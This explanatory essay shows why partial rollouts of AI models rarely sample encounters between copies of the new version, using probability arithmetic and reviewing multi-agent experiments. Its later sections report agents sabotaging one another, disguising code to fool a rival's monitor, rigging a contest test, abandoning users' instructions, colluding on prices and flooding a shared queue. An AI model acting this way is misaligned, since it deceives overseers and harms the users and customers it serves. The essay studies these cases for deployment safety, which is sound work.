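# Why partial rollouts under-sample interactions between copies of the same new AI model

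## Partial rollouts and the ways AI agents affect one another

An AI agent is a running instance of an AI model that works on a task for someone, such as fixing a bug or reordering stock for a shop. A company's fleet is all the agents it has running at once, which may number in the thousands. When the model's developer releases a new version, one option is to switch the whole fleet at once. A more cautious option is a partial rollout, which means switching a small share of the agents first, watching them for a while, and then switching the rest. The rollout fraction, p, is the share of agents on the new version at any moment. In full deployment, every agent runs the new version, so p = 1.

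Partial rollouts are older than AI agents. Software engineers call them canary releases, after the birds that miners carried underground because gas overcame canaries sooner than people. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's guidance on running reliable services, calls the part of a service that receives a change the canary and the rest the control. Engineers compare the two for a limited time, then go ahead with the change or reverse it.

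### What a canary is for

One purpose of a partial rollout is to limit the harm from a bad release, which shrinks in proportion to the traffic exposed to it. Google gives the example of a release with a bug that makes 20% of requests fail. If the release goes to all traffic, one request in five fails until someone fixes the bug. If it goes to 5% of traffic, only 1% of all requests fail (20% of 5%).

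The other purpose is to learn about the new version before everyone depends on it. Dilution makes this harder, because an error rate of 1% across a whole service can look like ordinary noise. Engineers therefore break the figures down by version, and the canary's 20% then stands out against a control that hardly fails. Google calls this contrast "a stark illustration of what a full deployment would bring". That is a fair inference for an ordinary web service, where one request fails or succeeds more or less regardless of the others, so the failure rate at 5% of traffic is a good guide to the rate at 100%. But the inference assumes that the canary's behaviour does not depend on how many other machines run the same release. Google's chapter has hints that it sometimes does: performance faults typically appear only under heavy load, and a metric such as queue depth may need a large canary population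 before it gives a clear signal.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) recommends the same practice for agents. In *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities*, AWS tells teams to start a new version of an agent's behaviour at 5–10% of traffic and to promote it only if the quality metrics show no problems. It lists an immediate switch to 100% as a common mistake and says teams should be able to restore the last known-good version in under five minutes. AWS distinguishes staged rollouts, which limit how many users a fault can reach, from A/B tests, which use the same machinery to split traffic but measure which variant performs better and need a test of statistical significance. The distinction is probably less clear in practice, because a team that promotes a version after the first 5–10% went well is using that result to predict how the next stage will go.

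### How fast the fraction grows

*Staggered Rollout Designs Enable Causal Inference Under Interference Without Network Knowledge* (Cortez, Eichhorn and Yu, 2022) describes a typical schedule from LinkedIn, in which an experiment reaches 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and then 20% of users over five days. The early steps are small for safety. When the schedule ends, 80% of users still have the old feature, and the company has to decide whether to give everyone the new one.

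Google also recommends rolling out in progressively larger stages, for a slightly different reason. A small first stage suits obvious signals such as crashes and failed requests, and a larger one can support subtler measurements. How long each stage lasts depends on how often the team releases, since a team that releases daily cannot watch one canary for a week.

Companies release AI models in much the same way. According to its *Code Suggestions Model Rollout Guide*, GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, gives a new model to its own staff first and lets selected customers opt out. The guide recommends releasing the model to everyone else by percentage. According to The Tech Outlook's *Grok 4.1 Rolls Out to All Users* (2025), xAI used preliminary builds of Grok 4.1 for a growing share of live traffic, without telling users, before it announced the model.

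OpenAI staged its GPT-6 Astra release by type of customer instead. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the model's release, explains that with the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. For this reason, OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. It planned to open advanced cybersecurity work first to a small group of alpha testers and later to more defenders through a programme named Daybreak Blue, with monitors in production that automatically stop activity that looks unauthorised.

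General access moved much faster. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, offered the model to selected organisations on the first day and promised it to the main paid ChatGPT plans in the following days. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that the businesses with early access were to use their head start to fix vulnerabilities. 9to5Mac's *GPT-6* reported that Business and Pro customers had Astra a day after launch, and subscribers on the $20 plan a few hours after that.

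This rollout is a sensible way to keep a dangerous capability out of the wrong hands for a while, but it provides little evidence about how agents behave among other agents. The stage with few users lasted about a day, and the early users were a selected group. OpenAI considers the risks of misuse by people and unauthorised actions by the model, but not how many Astra agents would be working alongside one another at each stage.

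The effects of a partial rollout can be hard to interpret even for single agents. In April 2026 Anthropic explained a run of complaints about its coding agent, Claude Code. Three separate changes had each reached a different slice of traffic on a different schedule. Together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, which was at first difficult to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. One of the changes was only an instruction to be less wordy. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that this instruction lowered quality by 3 percent in later tests. It also reports that Anthropic promised gradual rollouts and "soak periods" (time under observation before a change goes further) for anything that could affect the model's intelligence. Google strongly advises running one canary at a time because changes can overlap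 in this way.

### How agents reach one another

AI agents increasingly don't work alone, so a theory of partial rollouts needs to cover encounters between them. An encounter occurs whenever one agent's actions affect another, even if the two never converse.

AI agents affect one another most visibly through delegation. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that plans how to research a user's question and creates several other agents to search in parallel. If the lead agent divides the question badly, the search agents may do careful work on the wrong thing, and the lead agent has only their findings to write from. Agents in such a team often run on the same model, as they do in several of the products in Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025).

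In a shared codebase, agents affect one another through the files. If one agent renames a function while another is writing code that calls it by the old name, each change works by itself, but the program breaks when the two are combined. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a larger version of this situation, in which groups of agents were asked to build a fantasy game in one shared repository. Each agent had its own virtual machine and proposed changes to code the others were also using. A change that fitted the code when an agent started writing it might no longer fit an hour later.

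In another of the experiments, three to eight agents sold goods with the same wholesale cost, each trying to maximise its own profit. They played a Bertrand game, an economic model in which sellers compete only on price and buyers choose the cheapest, so one agent's price cut takes sales from all the others. In some runs, Anthropic removed every direct means of communication, but the agents could still see one another's prices on a public listings board.

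The last channel, shared capacity, requires even less contact between agents. Anthropic gave agents jobs to run through a system with limited bandwidth, and in some runs the agents had no other way to coordinate. An agent that asks more often whether its job can run uses up capacity that another agent's job needed. It sends the other agents no message and may not know they exist, and they can observe only a slow queue.

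Encounters can also stretch over days, because agents read what other agents wrote earlier. In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich followed the AI Village, a long-running project in which 27 agents from different developers share a group chat and documents and keep memory files. The agents once hallucinated a document and spent a day looking for it. When humans told them it did not exist, they took the correction for gaslighting, and an agent later recorded the episode in the Village's history as a formative moment. Kozobarich concludes that many of the failures there belong to the group rather than to any single agent. Although the Village is good evidence that errors spread between agents, it is a field site without controls and its population is deliberately mixed, so it offers little evidence about how copies of one model affect each other.

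Tests before release do not yet cover much of this. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson argues that agents that are safe individually may not be safe as a group, and points out that many agents share an environment, such as a large laboratory's single code repository. He also reviewed system cards, the reports in which developers describe their tests of a new model. As of August 2026, the only multi-agent evaluations he found in them were Vending Bench Arena, a simulated contest between AI-run businesses, and some basic tests in the card for Anthropic's Opus 5. Developers will therefore have to do much of their learning about interactions between agents during or after the rollout.

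### Who meets whom

Two agents are copies if they run the same version of a model, even if their tasks, instructions and histories differ. During a rollout, every agent in a same-version encounter runs the new version, while a mixed encounter includes both new-version and old-version agents. When the rollout fraction is small, most encounters involve only old-version agents.

How often each kind of encounter occurs depends on which agents meet. The simplest assumption is random mixing, in which whom an agent meets does not depend on either agent's version. If a tenth of the fleet has the new version, about one in ten of a new-version agent's encounters will then be with another copy, and the rest will be with older agents. Of all two-agent encounters in the fleet, the share between copies is roughly the square of the rollout fraction, or one in a hundred in this example, because both agents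 must have the new version. Random mixing is a reasonable assumption for a single open market in which the developer assigns versions at random, but a bad one for a team that upgrades all its agents together.

Full deployment is also a simplification, because some customers opt out of upgrades. Free ChatGPT users got GPT-6 about a month after the first paying customers, and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users* reports that they received a different model of the family, Luna. Agents also meet other companies' agents, which is partly why Anthropic expects behaviour to vary more outside its experiments than inside them. So the proportion of agents a new version meets that are copies of itself may level off well below 100%, though it will still usually be far higher than during a 5% rollout.

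Statisticians call this general problem interference, which occurs when one unit's treatment changes another unit's outcome. A vaccine also protects unvaccinated people, because their vaccinated neighbours are less likely to infect them. A new pricing rule that Uber tries on some of its users affects the rest, who compete for the same cars. The standard analysis of an experiment assumes that each unit's outcome depends only on its own treatment. Cortez and colleagues warn that when this assumption fails, the usual estimates can be wrong by any amount.

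Google gives a simple example of a canary interfering with its control. A client sends two requests in a row, the canary answers the first, and its answer changes the content of the second, which goes to the control. Both groups can then get worse without a difference appearing between them, so Google also advises checking each against an absolute standard. This check helps detect effects of the new version on the old one, but it cannot reveal effects among new-version agents that have rarely interacted.

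Suppose a new version checks a slow job queue more often than its predecessor did. In a 5% rollout with random mixing, it shares queues mostly with older agents, which check less often. Its jobs go through early and the older agents' jobs wait slightly longer, and both effects make the new release look better in a comparison by version. At full deployment, the older agents are gone, every agent checks as often as it can, and the checks use capacity that should go to jobs. The rollout accurately measured how the new version performs among older agents, but full deployment puts it among its copies. Another month at 5% would make that measurement more precise but add only a few encounters between copies, which will be normal after full deployment.

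## How often copies of the new version meet

If a developer chooses at random which agents to upgrade, and agents meet at random, each agent in an encounter runs the new version with probability p, regardless of which version the other runs. Both agents are therefore new with probability p² and both old with probability (1 − p)². The remaining encounters are mixed, and their share is 2p(1 − p) because either agent can be the new one.

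In a fleet with a million two-agent encounters a day, a 1% rollout produces 100 encounters between copies of the new version, 19,800 between a new agent and an old one, and 980,100 between old agents. The developer therefore sees the new version with an older agent about 200 times as often as it sees two copies of the new version together. Anthropic thinks encounters between agents could plausibly come to outnumber those that involve people. A busier fleet has more encounters of all three kinds, but their shares stay the same because they depend only on the rollout fraction, p.

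Geneticists have used the same squares for more than a century. G. H. Hardy (1908), in *Mendelian Proportions in a Mixed Population*, worked out how often two copies of a gene variant end up in one person if people choose partners without regard to it. Wilhelm Weinberg found the result independently that year, and *A century of Hardy-Weinberg equilibrium* (2008) gives the modern form, with shares of p², 2pq and q², where q is 1 − p. A recessive trait shows only in people who inherit the variant from both parents. If the variant makes up 1% of all copies of the gene, one person in 10,000 shows the trait, while about one in 50 carries the variant without showing it. (Hardy's own example used a rarer variant, at 1 in 10,000, which gives one affected person in 100 million.)

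A fault that appears only when two new-version agents meet is like a recessive trait, which appears only when an organism inherits two copies of a gene. Mixed encounters are like carriers of the trait, so a developer could study thousands of them without seeing the fault. Hardy also warned that non-random mating gives different results, and the results also differ when agents mostly meet their own version.

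### Encounters among three or more agents

Many encounters involve more than two agents. For an encounter to be entirely among copies, each additional agent must also run the new version, which multiplies the probability by p again, so the probability for k agents is p^k. The table shows the number of all-new encounters per million encounters of each size, using the LinkedIn schedule that Cortez and colleagues describe, with full deployment added.

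| Rollout fraction | Two agents | Three agents | Five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 2% | 400 | 8 | 0.0032 |
| 5% | 2,500 | 125 | 0.31 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 20% | 40,000 | 8,000 | 320 |
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

At a 1% rollout, a million three-agent encounters a day include about one in which all three agents run the new version. With a million five-agent encounters a day, such as a lead agent working with four search agents, an all-new group appears about once in 10,000 days, or 27 years. Going from 1% to 10% multiplies the number of all-new groups of five by 100,000, but even at 20% they are only about one in 3,000 groups of that size.

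The same arithmetic applies to an agent that keeps dealing with the same few others. *Graph Cluster Randomization* (Ugander, Karrer and colleagues, 2013) studies tests of new features on social networks, where a feature's value to a user depends on whether the user's friends have it. If each user gets the feature independently with probability p, then a user and all d of their friends have it with probability p^(d+1). When half the network has the feature (p = 50%), that probability is one in eight for a user with two friends and one in 2,048 for a user with ten.

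Ugander and colleagues describe an ordinary A/B test as a view into two parallel universes, one in which everybody has the feature and one in which nobody does. A user whose friends are split between the groups experiences neither. To decide which users approximate the first case, they consider requiring that all of a user's friends have the feature, as well as looser conditions, such as a minimum fraction of friends. More users meet a looser condition, but those users may not behave as they would if everyone had the feature.

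### Small fleets

The powers of p are exact, as expected shares, if the developer draws each agent's version separately. If it instead upgrades a fixed number of agents, K out of N, copies meet slightly less often, because an agent cannot meet itself. Once one new-version agent has a place in the encounter, only K − 1 of the other N − 1 agents are new. The probability that both agents are new is therefore

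K/N × (K − 1)/(N − 1).

Each additional agent adds another factor to the product, with one more subtracted from both K and N. Cortez and colleagues use this product for experiments that treat a fixed number of individuals.

For pairs, the correction is roughly 1/K. If 1,000 agents in a fleet of 100,000 have the new version, copies meet about 0.1% less often than p² implies, which hardly matters. If 10 agents in a fleet of 1,000 have it, a million two-agent encounters include 90 between copies instead of 100. Groups of five made up entirely of copies are less than a third as common as p^5 implies. In a fleet of 100, a 1% rollout is a single agent, which has no copies to meet.

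*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of correction to work out which AI models would sit together at six-player tables. In the game, players pay into a shared pool over ten rounds, and if the pool misses its target, a catastrophe may wipe out whatever they kept. The researchers ran tables where one model held one to five seats and another held the rest. From the measured payoffs, they calculated which models would spread if agents imitated higher earners.

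When the population had only six agents, and so formed a single group, this process favoured the model that contributed least, and groups succeeded less often. When 30 agents met at random, it favoured a model that contributed exactly its fair share, provided the risk of catastrophe was moderate or high. The number of agents also affects how imitation spreads, so the number of encounters explains only part of the difference.

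### One agent, the whole fleet and large groups

The p² rate is easy to misapply because it is a share of the whole fleet's encounters, not of one agent's. At p = 1%, two new-version agents meet in 0.01% of all encounters, but a given new-version agent meets a copy in 1% of its own. A million two-agent encounters have two million places, and new-version agents fill 20,000 of them. In 200 of those 20,000 places, or 1%, the other agent is also new. Those 200 places make up 100 encounters, or 0.01% of the million.

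The per-agent figure measures how closely a new agent's surroundings resemble full deployment, while the fleet-wide figure gives the number of same-version encounters available to examine. Going from 1% to 2% doubles both the number of new agents and each one's chance of meeting a copy, so encounters between copies quadruple. If an engineer searches the logs for every encounter involving the new version, the share between copies differs from both figures. At the 1% stage, it is 100 of 19,900, or about 0.5%.

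Large groups create the opposite confusion, because p² is the probability for one particular pair and a large group contains many pairs. The probability that a group of m agents includes at least two new ones is

1 − (1 − p)^m − mp(1 − p)^(m−1),

which is 1 minus the chance of no new agents and minus the chance of exactly one. For 20 agents at p = 5%, the chance of none is 36% and the chance of exactly one is 38%. That leaves 26% with at least two, about a hundred times the 0.25% for a single pair.

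A 5% rollout could well expose a fault that needs only two copies of the new version in a shared codebase, such as two agents making conflicting edits to one file, however many other agents are working nearby. But about 70% of the groups of 20 that include at least two new agents have exactly two, and the new version has a majority in only about one in two billion groups of 20. A fault that needs most of the group to be running the new version, such as sellers all keeping their prices high, will therefore almost never appear during the rollout.

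*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) mixes strategies that a model wrote to serve the group with selfish ones by the same model, in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256, and tests each composition 200 times. A randomly mixed rollout covers only one end of this range of compositions. At p = 5%, more than 99% of groups of 16 have three or fewer new-version agents.

Some real groups are larger still. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, hundreds of OpenAI agents took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and in September OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had worked together on a mathematics problem. At p = 1%, a randomly mixed group of 200 has a 60% chance of including at least two agents on the new version, and a group of 10,000 would include about 100. But a developer probably runs such a swarm on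 one version.

### What a comparison by version measures

These shares determine how much of the new version's behaviour shows up in a rollout's averages. Let Y_OO be the average outcome of an encounter between two old-version agents, Y_NO that of a mixed encounter and Y_NN that of an encounter between two new ones. The outcome could be the rate of incidents, such as broken builds. The fleet's average at rollout fraction p, written F(p), weights each outcome by its share:

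F(p) = (1 − p)²Y_OO + 2p(1 − p)Y_NO + p²Y_NN.

Multiplying out and collecting the powers of p gives

F(p) = Y_OO + 2p(Y_NO − Y_OO) + p²δ, where δ = Y_NN − 2Y_NO + Y_OO.

δ is the interaction effect, the part of the outcome that appears only when new-version agents meet each other. Suppose each new agent adds 0.1 percentage points to the incident rate of any encounter it takes part in. The rate is then 0.1 points higher in mixed encounters than in old–old ones and 0.2 points higher in new–new encounters, so δ is zero. If δ is not zero, the effect of two new agents meeting differs from twice the effect of one new agent meeting an old one.

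At full deployment, the total effect, measured as the change from the old average, is 2(Y_NO − Y_OO) + δ. Here δ has full weight, but at p = 1% its weight in the fleet's average is only one in 10,000.

Most teams compare the versions with each other instead of watching the fleet's average. Statisticians call the two groups in such a comparison arms. A new-version agent meets copies with probability p, so the new arm averages pY_NN + (1 − p)Y_NO. The old arm averages pY_NO + (1 − p)Y_OO. Subtracting the old arm from the new one gives

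difference between arms = (Y_NO − Y_OO) + pδ.

The comparison between the arms is more sensitive to the interaction effect than the fleet's average is, because the weight on δ is p instead of p². But at p = 1%, it still misses 99% of δ. The comparison also contains Y_NO − Y_OO only once, while the total effect contains it twice, because the comparison leaves out how the upgrades of an agent's partners affect its results. In the example where each new agent adds 0.1 points, the arms differ by 0.1, but full deployment raises the incident rate by 0.2.

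Hu, Li and Wager (2021), in *Average Direct and Indirect Causal Effects under Interference*, define these two parts for the general case. The direct effect is the average effect of a unit's own treatment on its own outcome, and the indirect effect is the average effect of its treatment on everyone else. They prove that when units receive treatment independently, the two effects add up to the rate at which the average outcome changes as p rises slightly. In the two-agent case, the direct and indirect effects are equal, so the slope of F(p) is twice the difference between the arms. A clean comparison at 1% is therefore good evidence about going to 2%, but the slope changes on the way to 100% unless δ is zero.

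Karwa, Airoldi and Rubin (2026), in *Average versus expected causal effects under interference*, show that the problem extends beyond pairs. Once an experimenter has specified who can affect whom, and how, any unit's outcome splits into a part due to its own treatment, a part due to the treatment of others, and an interaction between the two. The difference between arms includes this interaction averaged over the mix of treatments the experiment produces, which gives pδ here, whereas the total effect includes the interaction at full exposure.

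More data of the same kind does not help, because observing one mixture gives no information about another unless the experimenter assumes some relation between their outcomes. Karwa and colleagues call the irrelevant observations nuisance outcomes. Early in a rollout, nearly all the evidence about a new version comes from mixed encounters, which are nuisance outcomes when estimating the total effect.

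### When the safer-looking version is the worse one

A partial rollout can even make the new version look safer than the old one when a full rollout would cause more incidents. In an invented example, incidents occur in 1.0% of encounters between old-version agents, 0.9% of mixed encounters and 3.0% of encounters between new-version agents. The new version is slightly better than the old one among older agents and much worse among its copies. The interaction effect is 3.0 − 1.8 + 1.0 = 2.2 percentage points. If p is the new version's share of agents, the new arm's incident rate minus the old arm's is −0.1 + 2.2p percentage points, which is negative when p is below about 4.5%.

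| Rollout fraction | New arm | Old arm | Difference (points) | Whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.921% | 0.999% | −0.078 | 0.998% |
| 2% | 0.942% | 0.998% | −0.056 | 0.997% |
| 5% | 1.005% | 0.995% | +0.010 | 0.996% |
| 10% | 1.110% | 0.990% | +0.120 | 1.002% |
| 20% | 1.320% | 0.980% | +0.340 | 1.048% |
| 100% | 3.000% | – | – | 3.000% |

At a 1% rollout, the new version has about 8% fewer incidents than the old one, which would give a team good reason to promote it. It looks safer at any rollout fraction below about 4.5% (0.1 divided by 2.2). At 5%, the low end of the range that AWS recommends, the two versions have nearly the same incident rate. Full deployment triples the incident rate. These figures are exact averages, and a real team would also need enough encounters to tell such small differences from noise.

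The fleet's average incident rate reveals the problem even later. It falls until p reaches 4.5% and returns to its original 1.0% only when p is about 9.1%. Between those two values of p, the new version has a higher incident rate than the old one, but the fleet as a whole has fewer incidents than before the rollout.

In general, the comparison changes sign at p = (Y_OO − Y_NO)/δ. If copies had incidents in 10% of their encounters with each other instead of 3%, the sign would change at about 1.1%, so the most severe problems tend to surface early. A problem takes longer to surface when the new version behaves better among older agents. If the incident rate in mixed encounters were 0.5% instead of 0.9%, and the rate between copies were still 3%, the sign would change only at about 17%.

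In this kind of reversal, the sign always changes before the rollout reaches 50%, because δ is more than twice Y_OO − Y_NO whenever new–new encounters are worse than old–old ones. A developer that paused at 50% and had enough data would therefore see the correct sign. This assumes that each incident counts equally against both agents in the encounter.

When one agent can gain at another's expense, the comparison can mislead for much longer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) describes the Hawk–Dove game, in which two animals compete for a resource worth V. A Hawk fights for it, and a Dove retreats from a Hawk but shares with another Dove. When two Hawks meet, one is injured and loses C, which is greater than V. Rare Hawks do well because they mostly meet Doves. Under random mixing, Hawks outperform Doves until they make up V/C of the population, which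 could be 5% or 95%, even though a population of Hawks is always worse off than a population of Doves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defectors do better than cooperators in any mixture. If a new version behaved like a defector, a comparison of each agent's own results would favour it even when it made up 99% of the population.

The game that Huynh and colleagues gave to AI models has this property. They prove that, unless missing the target makes catastrophe certain, a player who contributes less than its tablemates has higher expected earnings than they do, whether or not the group reaches the target. In their mixed tables, a single agent that stopped contributing in the last round often caused the group to fail when the other players each contributed exactly their fair share. A developer that ranked two versions by their earnings at the same table would therefore pick the one that contributed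 less.

Online marketplaces provide evidence that such errors matter outside games. In *Price Experimentation and Interference*, Johari, Page and Weintraub (2023) analysed tests that raise the price of some products and leave the rest unchanged. Some customers switch to the cheaper products, so the more expensive ones lose sales they would have kept if every price had risen. The test can then show that a higher price lowers profit when raising all prices would increase it. When they fitted their model to published estimates for Airbnb in large US cities, every market was susceptible to this error in the usual type of test.

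That result comes from a model, but researchers have also measured the bias in practice. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (2020) analyzed an Airbnb experiment that raised guest fees on some listings, and found that interference could account for at least 32.6% of the estimated total effect. The customers were people, so this figure can't be used to estimate δ among AI agents.

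A partial rollout can also hide a benefit. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), larger models always cooperated with their own copies in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but ended up in mutual defection when paired with a small model that defected. If a developer gradually replaced the small model with one of the larger ones, the early stages would show almost none of the cooperation that full deployment would bring.

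## What copies do together that they do not do in mixed company

If the interaction effect δ is close to zero, a shortage of encounters between copies does little harm, because a developer can estimate the change in those encounters by doubling the change it observes in mixed ones. Whether small rollouts mislead depends on how often δ is large. Measuring δ requires outcomes for old agents together, new agents together, and a mixture of the two. Most experiments on AI agents supply only one of these, the outcome for a group of copies of a single model. They still show how copies affect one another, and some of the mechanisms are more likely than others to make groups of copies behave differently from mixed groups.

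### Identical choices

In an early version of its game-building experiment, Anthropic started 30 agents on the same model at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in the shared code) named "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, agents wrote short fiction with no guidance on the subject, and agents in several separate runs called their first piece "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to build something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer (a program that draws images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself. These agents could talk to one another, but those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

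Anthropic's explanation is that agents differ only in their underlying model, the software around it, and their context, meaning the instructions and history they are working from. If all three match, agents will often do the same thing even when they have a huge range of options.

A little algebra shows when this matters for a rollout. Suppose the new version picks option i with probability aᵢ, the old version picks it with probability bᵢ, and agents choose independently. Two new agents then make the same choice with probability Σaᵢ², two old agents with probability Σbᵢ², and a mixed pair with probability Σaᵢbᵢ. The interaction effect on the rate of matching choices is

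δ = Σaᵢ² − 2Σaᵢbᵢ + Σbᵢ² = Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)².

The sum of squares cannot be negative, and it is zero only if the two versions pick each option at the same rate. So if harm comes from two agents making the same choice, a mixed pair is safer than the average of the two kinds of same-version pair, and the difference grows as the versions' rates move further apart.

For example, suppose the new version picks one branch name 60% of the time, as in Anthropic's experiment, and the old version picks a different name 40% of the time. Ignoring rarer coincidences, names clash in 36% of pairs of new copies, 16% of pairs of old copies and no mixed pairs. Under random mixing, the fleet's clash rate starts at 16%, falls to 11% when the rollout reaches 31%, and returns to 16% at about 62%. Until then, the upgrade would seem to have reduced clashes, but at full deployment the rate is 36%.

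Two versions from one developer may well share their favourite names, in which case δ would be small. Anthropic reports no run that mixes versions. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found marked similarities even between different companies' models, both in their creative work and in the errors they make. There is good evidence that copies make identical choices, but much less evidence that they do so more often than an old and a new version would.

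Clashing branch names are easy to fix, but identical choices do more harm when agents share a scarce resource. In Anthropic's job-queue experiment, agents with no other way to coordinate set up background programs that polled the system 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117.

This resembles the earlier invented example of a new version that checks a queue too often, but it is weaker evidence about copies than it seems. Each agent gains by asking more often, whatever model the others run, so a mixed group might flood the queue just as badly. If the old version already behaves this way, the upgrade changes little and δ is probably small. Whether the agents are copies matters here only if some versions would ask less often, and Anthropic's result does not separate the effect of having many agents from the effect of having identical ones.

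Identical behaviour can also spoil cooperation. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with communication, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same moment, which sharply reduced their total rewards.

### Cooperation that depends on the partner

Agents can make identical choices without knowing anything about one another. A large δ can also arise when agents treat a partner differently because they believe it resembles them. In a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If the players are sure to make the same choice, those are the only two possible outcomes. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good reason to cooperate. It is under evidential decision theory, because each player's choice is evidence of the other's, but not under causal decision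 theory, because neither choice causes the other.

Kundu and colleagues tested nine AI models in this situation. They told each model how similar the other player was to it, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and collected ten decisions at each level. When the instructions did not mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six models (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B) always defected at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%.

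The other three models did not follow this pattern. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every similarity level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often, 70% of the time, at a similarity of 80%, but stopped cooperating at higher scores. GPT-4o sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected throughout, and its cooperation increased only slowly as similarity rose.

The models' written reasoning suggests that self-interest explains much of the cooperation. Some models treated the score, s, as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. With textbook payoffs, each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner gets 0. If a model assumes that a partner who isn't matching its choice will defect whatever it does, cooperating yields 3s on average and defecting yields 1, so cooperating is better when s is above one third. If it assumes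 that such a partner will do the opposite of what it does, defecting yields s + 5(1 − s) on average, and cooperating is better only when s is above five sevenths, or about 71%. Most models that reasoned this way made the first assumption.

Kundu and colleagues also extended this reasoning to larger groups. Exact copies in a symmetric game reach the best outcome available when all players use the same strategy. If each pair of players has similarity b, a group of n players falls short of that outcome by at most 1 − b^(n−1) of the range of possible payoffs. At 90% similarity, the maximum shortfall is 10% for two players and 34% for five. In the experiments too, similarity was much less effective at producing cooperation among more than two players.

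These results could imply a large δ, since the same model can cooperate fully with a supposed copy and never with a stranger. But real agents seldom receive a similarity score, and some models responded even to uninformative ones. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable, and Gemini and Claude responded to random scores. When models judged similarity by reading another model's reasoning, they consistently rated it highly similar to their own. An agent that takes every partner for a near-copy will treat old and new versions alike, which would bring δ towards zero.

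*The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) varied only what models were told about their opponents. In each of 20 rounds, a model received 10 points and chose how many to put into a shared pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. Some models were told that they were playing "another AI agent", and others that they were playing themselves. In the first two studies, the second message was false because GPT-4o was playing Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick was playing Qwen3.

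In the first study, this message changed average contributions by up to about four points, and the direction of the change depended on the models' other instructions. Apart from Llama 4, models told to put the common good first generally contributed less when playing a supposed copy, and models told to maximise their own payoff contributed more. The second study reworded the instructions, stopped reminding models in every round who their opponent was, and no longer asked them to explain their reasoning. Most of the differences then shrank to less than one point.

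The third study used four real copies of each model. With instructions to favour the group, Claude Sonnet 4 gave up to about 2.5 points more when told it was playing itself, whereas in the first study the same kind of instruction had made it give less. Seven of the third study's 12 comparisons were statistically significant. Every game was between copies, so the study measures the effect of being told about a copy, not the effect of playing a copy instead of a different model. If agents in a fleet cannot tell which version their partners run, this effect may not occur.

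Sellers can cooperate at their customers' expense without any message about similarity. In Anthropic's pricing game, agents with a private channel began to collude almost at once, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Without direct communication, agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by using the public listings board. Price matching requires a seller to predict how its rivals will respond, which is plausibly easier when those rivals are copies of it. But a seller can also learn its rivals' habits by watching the board, and Anthropic does not compare the result with a market of mixed models.

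### Copies with incompatible orders

Copies can have incompatible goals because they may work for different people. Anthropic based one experiment on a conflict it had observed in real use. It asked three agents running the same model to port a Python program, but assigned each a different target language. All three worked on the same machine, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic observed them for four hours and repeated the test 120 times for each model.

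All the models quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. Agents disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's. One agent planned to make its Rust program identify itself as the TypeScript version so that a rival's monitoring program would leave it alone.

How the conflicts ended depended heavily on the model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce. In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either one agent ended the conflict by locking the others out, or the conflict was still unresolved after the four hours. The more capable Mythos-class agents still often locked the others out first, then restored their access and negotiated.

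A truce is better than sabotage, but it does not give every user what they asked for. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to a performance contest between the languages. In one of them, the Rust agent looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losing agents handed over the program and abandoned their own users' instructions. The three users had each asked for a different language, and might reasonably have preferred the agents to stop and ask them.

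Anthropic counts a truce only if all three agents agree to it, while a single agent can end the conflict by force. In a mixed group, one Opus 4.6 agent could therefore prevent a truce between two Mythos 5 agents, and the new version's main improvement might rarely appear unless all three agents were Mythos 5. With random mixing and a 5% rollout, that would happen in one such conflict in 8,000. A Mythos 5 agent might instead persuade the older one, or lock it out before negotiating. Anthropic ran no mixed trios, so its results don't show which is more likely.

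### From one version's copies to the next

The migration test measures what happens when copies of one version meet and when copies of a later version meet. These are two of the three outcomes that δ requires. Other experiments also find large differences between versions that are hard to predict from tests of single agents.

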